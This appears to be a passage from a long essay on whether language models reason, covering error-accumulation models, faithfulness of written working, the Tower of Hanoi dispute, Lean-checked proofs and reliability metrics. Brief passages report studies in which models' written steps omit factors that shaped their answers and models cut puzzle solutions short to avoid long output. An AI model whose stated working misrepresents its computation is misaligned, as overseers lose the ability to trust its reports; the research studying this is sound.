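Raju and Netrapalli found that the formula pⁿ fits real models badly. They suggest that a model pays slightly too much attention to irrelevant tokens, that these inaccuracies build up over a long text, and that the model writes a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. In the simplest version of their formula, the accuracy on a task of length c is

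```
1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))
```

where r measures the noise. If r is 1/10,000, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Independent errors that gave the same 63% at length 100 would give 80% and 40% at the other two. A single procedure with accumulating noise can therefore look nearly perfect and then fail quite suddenly, so a steep drop on longer problems is weaker evidence of heuristics than it seems. GPT-3's failure at multiplication just outside the sizes it had trained on is still telling.

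Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts, and it usually fitted well. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. When the prompt laid out a digit-by-digit method and required every intermediate result, the formula fitted that model too. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been using different methods for different lengths. They infer this from scores alone, but if they are right, written instructions can make a model use one algorithm consistently when it otherwise wouldn't.

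### Does the written working carry the computation?

Claude described carrying the 1 after it had answered 95, so the description can't have helped produce the answer. Steps written out before an answer can help produce it, and researchers test whether they do by deleting or altering some of them and checking whether the answer changes.

The evidence is mixed. Models solve hard problems more often when they write out steps first, and theoretical work shows that extra written tokens let a transformer compute things it otherwise couldn't. But *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) also reviews studies, including work by Lanham and colleagues and by Paul and colleagues, in which models ignored details of their own text. In other studies, models trained to write irrelevant steps still answered correctly. Some written steps also leave out factors that influenced the answer.

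Levy and colleagues propose an account that fits both kinds of result. Imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory resets every ten seconds and you can add only one word each time. You would write down whatever you needed in order to continue, perhaps in a private code, and you would leave out most of the thinking in between. A language model is in a similar position. If Sₖ is the text so far and M is one pass through the network, then

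```
Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ followed by M(Sₖ)
```

The model can recompute from the text anything that passes from one step to the next. The text therefore holds the *state* of the computation, meaning the information that later steps need, but it doesn't have to show how the model computed anything.

Their example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from all the earlier ones. For example, 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. The list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" contains everything the program needs to get 42, but it doesn't explain 42. The program could even store each number with ten added, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtract the ten before using it. It would still get 42, but anyone who read the stored numbers as Catalan numbers would misunderstand all of them.

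This account explains why deleting the written steps sometimes makes no difference to the answer. A model that can solve a problem in one pass doesn't need to store intermediate results in text. Tests on easy questions may therefore underestimate how much the written steps matter on hard ones.

Levy and colleagues go further and deny that the working is a faithful explanation of the computation. The studies they cite show that it is often unfaithful, not that it always is. In the long addition, the lines don't explain how the model got from 6 + 8 + 1 to 15. But if changing a carry changes the later digits as the column method requires, and this holds for many different sums, then the lines are a faithful account of the carrying.

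Højer argues that researchers who speak of reasoning in language models are describing the format of the output, not the logic of the system that produces it. That is fair if a model's written steps don't affect its later output, but less fair if each line depends on the previous one in the way the rule requires, because that dependence is part of how the system produces the output.

### Choosing what to write next

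Column addition leaves no choice about which column comes next, but many problems do leave a choice. In *First Heuristic Then Rational*, Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) use problems like this one:

```
Peggy has 5 apples.
Walter has 2 more apples than Peggy.
Judy's mother has 3 fewer apples than Peggy.
Judy has 2 more apples than Walter.
How many apples does Judy have?
```

The shortest solution goes from Peggy to Walter to Judy, but a model that picks sentences because they share a name with the question may waste a step on Judy's mother. Aoki and colleagues call this a heuristic, meaning a superficial cue for choosing what to write rather than a neuron that favours certain answers. When they added an irrelevant sentence to school word problems, Google's PaLM 2 used it in 18% of problems if the sentence was random and in 58% if it shared a name with the question. For GPT-4, the figures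 were 21% and 36%.

The main experiment used five-step problems. The researchers supplied the correct steps up to some point and checked whether the model next chose the sentence it needed or a similar but irrelevant one. Four models chose the irrelevant sentence more often when they were further from the answer, typically more than half the time in the early steps. The trend was clearest in PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Aoki and colleagues conclude that models can look only a few steps ahead, so they rely on superficial cues at first and choose more rationally as they get closer to the answer. The tree-searching network behaved similarly when the goal was too many steps away for its six layers.

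These models are old, and the team studied only their written output. Still, the result suggests that writing out the steps turns heuristics into an algorithm only if a rule determines the choice of each step. A model that picks its next step based on a shared name is not following such a rule, however accurately it does the arithmetic.

More recent models do adjust their approach. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE of Thinking*, use "heuristic" as mathematics teachers do, for deliberate moves such as working backwards or trying special cases. They labelled these moves in the written solutions of six models. Accuracy fell more when a small change to a problem made the original approach useless than when it didn't. But the mix of moves also changed more, so the lower scores don't show that the models were just repeating a familiar solution. Because the labels are based only on what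 the models wrote, they don't show what the models computed.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A short algorithm solves it by moving all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moving the largest, and then moving the others on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack.

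In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to models that write out their working at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero once there were more than about eight disks. As the puzzles approached that point, the models also began to write less working. When the prompt included the algorithm, accuracy collapsed at about the same point. The researchers took this as a sign that the models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding them.

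Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by Claude Opus, blames the models' failures on the design of the tests. A full solution takes about ten tokens per move, so the models' limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to avoid a long answer. Another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river, has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the models scored zero for failing to solve it. When Lawsen instead asked models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they did very well, though in only a few trials.

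Lawsen is right about the river puzzle, and the Apple team's revised paper focuses on versions with fewer than six pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four.

The limit on length explains much less. With eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal or wrong move around move 40 or 50 of 255, long before they reached the limit. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no answer reached the limit of 30,000 tokens. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled with about eight or more disks. The programs show that models can state the algorithm, but the Apple team was testing whether they can execute it.

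An accumulation of small random errors is a better explanation. Raju and Netrapalli gave models a simple rule for choosing which disk to move at every turn, and accuracy declined roughly as their formula predicts. They conclude that these errors cause the collapse, rather than a failure of reasoning. One Apple result is harder to explain this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

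Meyerson and colleagues then solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write long working before it answers. An ordinary program split the task into single moves. For each one, the model received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The program collected repeated answers for each move until one led by three votes, and discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted.

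Errors were independent enough for voting to work. In two earlier runs over the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both. In the full run, the model made repeated errors on a few moves, one of which needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers made repeated errors less common.

This is strong evidence that text can carry a computation, because each call to the model started afresh with little to work from except the written position. The Apple team had asked only for a list of moves, so a model that didn't also write down the positions had to reconstruct them from the list. Meyerson's sequence of moves follows an exact algorithm, but the model and the ordinary program executed it together, since the program ran the loop, held the votes and passed on the positions. All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the results provide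 little evidence of how far the strongest models of late 2026 could get unaided.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

One general objection to heuristics is that their errors compound. If every part of a system is only usually right, a long argument built from them will almost certainly contain a mistake. Mathematics is a good test because a single invalid step makes a proof fail.

On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about *class groups*. A class group measures how far a number system departs from the rule that every number factors into primes in only one way. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the proof shows that a certain part of these groups has an average size of exactly 2. Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on an internal version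 of Gemini 4, produced the proof under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that the main paper is 191 pages long, and that mathematicians had settled the corresponding case for the prime 3 in 1971 but had been unable to settle the case for 5 since then.

Google DeepMind reports that it verified the main theorems with Lean, a program for checking proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms and earlier results. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of getting each step of a 1,000-step proof right. Without a checker, the chance of a valid proof is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If a checker tests each step before the model goes on, the model needs about ten attempts per step, or 10,000 in all. Errors then make the process slower and more expensive, but they don't make the proof invalid. The model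 still has to choose useful steps, since a valid step may not help complete the proof.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) used this approach because language models are too unreliable to trust alone. Its best system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. A much simpler system that alternated between a model's attempts and Lean's checks solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest.

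These results refute the argument from compounding errors by showing that unreliable parts can produce long valid arguments when something catches the mistakes. But they don't show that the parts were heuristics. The Cohen–Lenstra proof doesn't show how Gemini 4 computes each token, and a model with exact internal procedures could have written the same proof.

The models probably found the argument, and Lean guaranteed it. A defender of the classical view could reply that Lean did the reasoning, since it applies structure-sensitive rules to structured symbols and provides the guarantee of consistency that Højer finds missing in language models. But as a checker, Lean only accepts or rejects what it receives. Random strings of symbols would practically never pass, so the models must have supplied steps far better than chance.

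A checked proof shows that the theorem is true as formally stated. If the theorem is new, the proof also shows that the system didn't copy a finished proof from its training text. It doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much depended on Pagano's guidance, or whether the system treated earlier steps as reasons for later ones. It also may not help people understand the result. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported that mathematicians were racing to simplify AI proofs.

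*Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, from Anthropic, reports that Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in about eleven days, using only Lean's three standard axioms. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem, so the project tests sustained accuracy more than discovery. Anthropic published excerpts from Claude's reasoning alongside a timeline of the proof. The excerpts show what Claude wrote as it worked, but to learn whether those passages guided the proof, researchers would have to alter them and see whether Claude's next steps changed.

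## Can reasoning come in degrees?

A proof checker either accepts or rejects a proof, but systems that write proofs differ in how many problems they can solve and how often they fail. On a graded account, a system can likewise reason a little or a lot, or reason better about sums than about syllogisms, and there may be no exact point at which reasoning begins.

On a graded account, once we know how widely and how reliably a system gets things right, and by what means, there is no further fact about whether it reasons. This goes further than saying that some reasoners are more skilled than others, which everyone accepts. A defender of the classical view can say that two pupils both apply the rules of subtraction and that one makes more slips, because on that view whether a pupil follows the rules is a yes-or-no matter, separate from skill.

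The degree to which a system reasons could depend on the range of problems it can handle, how reliable it is within that range, and how stable its answers are when we reword a problem without changing it. Researchers can measure all of these from the system's answers alone. The degree could also depend on how small the mechanism is relative to the number of cases it handles, which researchers can measure only by examining the system's internals.

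### Two systems with the same score

Take the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and two invented systems. System A is always right when both numbers are 94 or less, and always wrong otherwise. That covers 95 × 95 = 9,025 sums. System B has a 90.25% chance of getting any sum right, whatever the numbers, and each attempt is independent of the others. If we ask each system every sum once, both will score about 90%. The difference appears when we ask five times:

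| Share of the 10,000 sums | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 90.25% | 90.25% |
| Right five times running | 90.25% | about 60% |
| Right at least once in five | 90.25% | over 99.99% |

The 60% figure is 0.9025⁵. System A is perfectly reliable within a limited range, while System B covers every sum but isn't fully reliable on any of them.

Whether System A or System B is more useful depends on whether we can check answers or repeat attempts. If a checker rejects wrong answers, as Lean does for proofs, System B will soon get any sum right by retrying, but System A will never get 97 + 2 right. A vote among five attempts raises System B's accuracy to at least 99% but doesn't improve System A's. If we have neither a checker nor time for repeated attempts, we may prefer System A, provided we know where its range ends.

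We can't tell from the answers how either system works. System A could be a table with 9,025 correct entries, or it could add in columns and go wrong whenever a number is above 94. System B could use an exact column method but be subject to random interference. Low reliability is therefore not evidence that a system has no rule.

### Three tiers of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) grade understanding by the kind of mechanism behind it. They treat understanding as grasping connections and distinguish it from general reasoning ability, so their scheme doesn't directly grade reasoning. But what they place in the top tier is close to executing an algorithm.

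The lowest tier is *conceptual understanding*, in which a model connects different appearances of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers raised this feature's activation to ten times its usual maximum, the model identified itself as the bridge.

In *state-of-the-world understanding*, a model connects such features into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and may update them as things change. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate updating with OthelloGPT, the network that tracks a game board. When researchers changed a disc in its internal board, it predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board. Its training had left out one opening, which accounts for a quarter of all possible games, but it still predicted legal moves in games that began that way. In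 the last few moves of a game, though, it seemed to rely less on its board, perhaps because simple heuristics were enough by then.

The highest level is *principled understanding*, in which a model has a compact circuit that produces the right answers for a whole class of problems. The main example comes from *grokking*, in which a network suddenly improves on new problems long after it has memorised its training problems.

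Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. The network soon got all its training problems right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new problems rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement, called grokking, happened only when training penalised large connection strengths, a penalty that favours simpler solutions.

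At various points in training, the researchers switched off the general method to see what memorisation could do alone, then switched off everything except the general method. They found that the general method had formed before the scores on new problems improved, and that the penalty then removed the memorised answers. Beckmann and Queloz describe the result as a network replacing a store of separate facts with the principle that connects them. One circuit then covers all 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

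Grokking supports a graded account in one respect, since the network had both methods for a long time and the balance between them shifted gradually. The change would have looked more like a switch to anyone who saw only the network's scores on new problems. We can't assume language models learn arithmetic this way. Nikankin's team saw heuristics accumulate in Pythia-6.9B without one method replacing another, though they couldn't examine the earliest part of its training.

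A circuit like this stops changing when training ends. Beckmann and Queloz say it provides *crystallized* understanding, in contrast to *fluid* understanding, which is the ability to find a new rule while working on a problem. In the ARC puzzles, which test fluid understanding, the solver sees a few pairs of pictures and has to find the rule that turns one picture in each pair into the other. Beckmann and Queloz report that language models usually do worse on these puzzles than people do, but they don't think this cancels the understanding that a model acquired in training.

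### Where an ensemble of heuristics falls

A model belongs to several tiers at once. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix of mechanisms", in which recitation, shallow shortcuts and general circuits run in parallel and all influence the answer. They compare the output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" by promoting sports in general, while another responds to the name by promoting basketball.

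They don't assign an ensemble of heuristics to one tier either. They cite the same four studies of ordinary addition twice, first to show that language models have general circuits like the one for modular addition, and later as an example of many independent heuristics combining. Both descriptions can be right, because the rules in an ensemble differ. A rule that reads the last digit from a circle of period 10 helps with every sum, so it belongs to a principled mechanism, while a rule that promotes a handful of unrelated results is closer to a memorised fact. The ensemble's rank depends on which rules contribute most to its answers, and the 28 neurons that Llama uses for sums, months, weekdays and hours are the best candidates for the top tier.

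Beckmann and Queloz cite a method by Merullo and colleagues (2025) that could help sort the rules. It measures how much small changes to a model's weights increase its errors, averaged over many inputs. The average rises a lot when the changed weights are used for many inputs, but little when they are used for only a few, because most inputs are unaffected. When Merullo's team removed rarely used components, the model became worse at reciting text and recalling facts without a source to read, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically.

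Beckmann and Queloz accept that people also rely on heuristics, but think that people, unlike models, can override them and look for fewer, more general principles. They also warn that we can't tell from a model's success over a broad range of problems whether it relies on a few principles or many shortcuts. If we can't, the model's record gives us less reason to trust it on the next problem than the same record would give us to trust a person.

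### How hard a problem can a model solve?

An average score depends on the test as well as the model, so it is a poor measure of degree. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) separates their effects by rating the questions first. Its 18 rubrics each rate how much a question demands of one ability or kind of knowledge, from 0 to 5 or more. For example, a puzzle might link five groups through four statements, such as "all A are B" and "no C are D", and ask how the first group relates to the last. It might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds.

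GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus ratings of five people on a sample. The team then tested 15 models and defined each model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher.

Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the test repeated the hardest of those questions 500 times, the model's score would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

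Two of the rubrics deal with things that can distort a score. One rates how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorised a common one. The other rates how long a competent person would need to answer it. Ten easy additions marked as a single question are harder to get entirely right than one addition, but they require no more skill with numbers. Rating the time separates a model that can't do a step from one that can but makes occasional mistakes over a long task.

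Models trained to write out long reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1, were clearly better at logical and quantitative reasoning. They were also better at picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, at answering questions about what other people think. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size.

The ratings also helped to predict which questions a model would get right. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based only on the ratings averaged 0.84 for familiar kinds of task, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the question text did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

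Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version published in Nature, concludes that AI systems can reason, but "only up to a point", and the method locates that point for each model. The summary reports that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning benchmark and below 15% on a harder one. This explains why studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether models reason.

However, the method locates the difficulty level at which wrong answers begin to outnumber right ones. If the rubrics rate all two-digit sums alike, with 95 + 2 no harder than 94 + 2, the method can't detect a gap at 95 and so can't distinguish Systems A and B. Each system gets about 90% of the sums at that level right.

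### Right once or right every time

Researchers have to ask each question more than once to distinguish the two systems. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes two measures for this. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k are. In the table above, the last row is pass@k for five attempts, and the row before it is pass^k.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by the share of single attempts that succeeded (58.31%), but second by the share of tasks completed all 20 times (46.89%). Kimi-K3 completed 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% every time.

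If Astra had resembled System B, with the same 58.31% chance on every task, it would have completed about 0.002% of them 20 times in a row. It is much more like System A, because it nearly always completes a large set of tasks and seldom or never completes another set. Kimi-K3 can complete a wider range of tasks, but far less reliably. Real models can therefore differ in the same way as the two invented systems, and ranking them by single attempts hides this difference.

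Two other studies found that stronger models differ from weaker ones mainly in reliability. *CausalDS* (2026) gave three models ten attempts at each of 45 problems about cause and effect in data. On the yes-or-no problems, Astra's results changed little with repetition. Given five attempts, GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B solved almost as many problems as Astra at least once, but far fewer every time. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared two models, Luna and Sol, on finding the causes of faults, with three attempts per case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, the stronger model. But Luna solved 32–36% of cases on some attempts and not others, compared with 7–8% for Sol.

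Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from a two-year period and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. However, their definition of reliability is broader and includes whether a model takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, copes with faulty tools, and states confidence that matches its results. A model could get the same tasks right every time and still do poorly on several of these measures. They also tested earlier models than Astra, so the findings don't necessarily conflict.

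They measure the consistency of results as follows, where p is the share of runs in which a system succeeds at a task:

```
consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks
```

System A scores 1, because p is always 1 or 0. Over many runs, System B scores 0.805², or about 0.65. But a system that gave 7 as the answer to every sum would also score 1, since it would always get the same sums right and the same sums wrong. Consistency can't measure how far a system reasons unless we combine it with range.

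*BrainBench* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right in 80% of runs but gets only half of the questions right in all ten runs, and takes this inconsistency as a sign of "stochastic reasoning rather than robust understanding". It is certainly a sign that the model is unreliable. Whether the model lacks a rule or applies one with some interference depends on its mechanism, as it did for System B.

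### The same question in other words

In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) measured stability under rewording and five other properties. They gave seven models 975 questions and asked each question three times. They also reworded each question in three ways, by replacing a word with a synonym, reordering clauses, and translating it into French and back.

In the study, when DeepSeek-V3 had first answered a question correctly, it also got the reworded versions right 93% of the time. The figure was 90% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 61% for Microsoft's small Phi-2 model. System B would score about 90% on this test even if wording made no difference to it, because it gets any question wrong about one time in ten. To isolate the effect of rewording, we would need to know how often each model repeats a correct answer when the wording stays the same. The study's separate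 measure of repetition doesn't provide this, because it covers all questions, not just those the model first got right.

Unclear answers also affect the measure of repetition. Llama 3.1 70B scored only 0.287 for agreement between its three answers to each question in a set of yes-or-no questions. At least two of any three yes-or-no answers must match, so at least one of the three pairs always agrees, and the score can't fall below 0.333 if every answer is clear. Some of the responses must therefore have contained no clear answer, which explains at least part of the apparent inconsistency.

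Şenol and colleagues also checked whether each sentence of a model's written working contradicted the one before. Consistency between sentences was not significantly related to whether the answers were right. Phi-2 had the most coherent working but the fewest correct answers. The check is crude, since a one-sentence answer gets a perfect score, but it suggests that a model can write consistent steps without getting more answers right.

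### Is any threshold arbitrary?

If reasoning comes in degrees, how much of it does a system need before we can say that it reasons? Zhou and colleagues set their threshold at a 50% chance of success because psychologists who design tests traditionally do. A different threshold can change the result. Suppose two models both have a 50% chance at level 4, but one has a 90% chance at level 3.5 and the other only at level 2. They tie at the 50% threshold but are 1.5 levels apart at a 90% threshold. The number of repetitions also matters, as Astra's move from fifth place to second shows.

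Someone who thinks reasoning comes in degrees can reply, without evidence about mechanisms, that the lack of a sharp boundary is a problem only for people who insist on a yes or no. Some men are clearly balder than others, even though no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. Similarly, we can report the whole curve and choose a cut-off when a decision requires one, based on how bad a mistake would be.

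Some boundaries, however, are not a matter of choice. A set of partial rules either picks out the right answer for every problem in a range or it doesn't. For two-digit sums, we could check this by testing all 10,000. For a range too large to test, we would need to know the rules and prove that they work together, as McCracken and colleagues did for their idealised model of modular addition.

### Does one number hide too much?

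Systems A and B got the same score for different reasons, which is a reason to distrust any single measure of reasoning. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

In practice, using a single number may lose less information than this suggests. When Şenol's team combined their six measures with different weights for different uses, the ranking of the models changed little. Models that were more often correct also tended to repeat their answers, with a correlation of 0.93. But some of the team's other measures are linked by design, because stability under rewording is calculated only from questions the model first got right, and efficiency is calculated partly from correctness.

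Someone who thinks reasoning comes in degrees can best reply by comparing systems on every dimension and accepting that some comparisons have no answer. One system reasons more than another if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. If one system is more reliable within its range and the other has a wider range, neither reasons more than the other. This makes the account less tidy, but we already say similar things about people. A careful accountant may be the better reasoner in some respects and an inventive mathematician who makes slips may be better in others, with neither better overall.

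### Would a lookup table score well?

A complete table of the 10,000 sums would have full range and perfect reliability. If it also stored every rewording, it would be perfectly stable. Block's conversation machine would do just as well with conversations. On a graded account based only on answers, both would count as excellent reasoners.

Only compactness can place a lookup table low on a scale of reasoning, since a table needs a separate entry for every case. Judging a system's compactness depends entirely on evidence about its mechanism, because a lookup table could pass any finite test.

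It is also unclear which parts of the model to count. Llama's 28 addition neurons are a very compact mechanism, but they depend on attention heads that fetch the numbers and later layers that produce the answer. If we counted all 8 billion parameters, the mechanism would be far larger than a table of two-digit sums.

A better measure is how much each system would have to add to handle more cases. To go from two-digit to three-digit sums, a table needs 990,000 new entries, while the column method needs no new rules. An ensemble of heuristics would be closer to the table if it needed many new rules for each extra digit, and closer to the column method if it used the same rules for new tasks, as Llama does with months and weekdays. Queloz counts this economy of principles as part of systematic thought.

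### Are degrees of accuracy degrees of reasoning?

Even a compact and reliable mechanism might not be reasoning. A pocket calculator scores high on all four dimensions within its range, yet few people would say it reasons at all. A critic can conclude that these dimensions measure how well a system executes a procedure, not whether it reasons.

Chan and colleagues raise a related objection to studies that treat base models and instruction-trained models as differing only in degree. A base model learns to continue text plausibly, whether or not the result is correct. Instruction training uses responses that are all meant to succeed, so it is fair to judge the trained model by whether its answers are correct. If the first kind of model scored 60% and the second scored 80%, the scores would not belong on the same scale, because only the second model's training aimed at correct answers.

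Højer comes closer to measuring reasoning by defining how closely a model follows a rule of inference. If a rule leads from x to y, the model follows it to within δ when

```
P(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ
```

Given "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "it rained", a model with a small δ would almost always continue with "the streets are wet". The formula allows for degrees, but Højer again treats them as degrees of stability, not of reasoning. The formula could also underrate a good model that spreads its probability over several correct ways of stating the conclusion.

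Someone who thinks reasoning comes in degrees can answer the calculator example by measuring range across all the subjects people reason about. A calculator covers almost none of them, so it ranks very low. This reply needs only scores, but it awkwardly gives a high rank to a machine that combines thousands of separate calculators, each for a different subject, even if none of them can use another's results.

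The alternative is to add a dimension for how much a system's conclusions depend on what it treats as reasons for them. If a model concludes that the streets are wet because it rained, changing its internal representation of the rain should change that conclusion and others that rest on it, such as whether to take an umbrella. The thousands of separate calculators would fail this test. Researchers already run small versions of it with patching, as when they swapped one month for another inside Llama. Repeating or rewording the question can't replace such experiments, because the separate calculators could pass those tests too.
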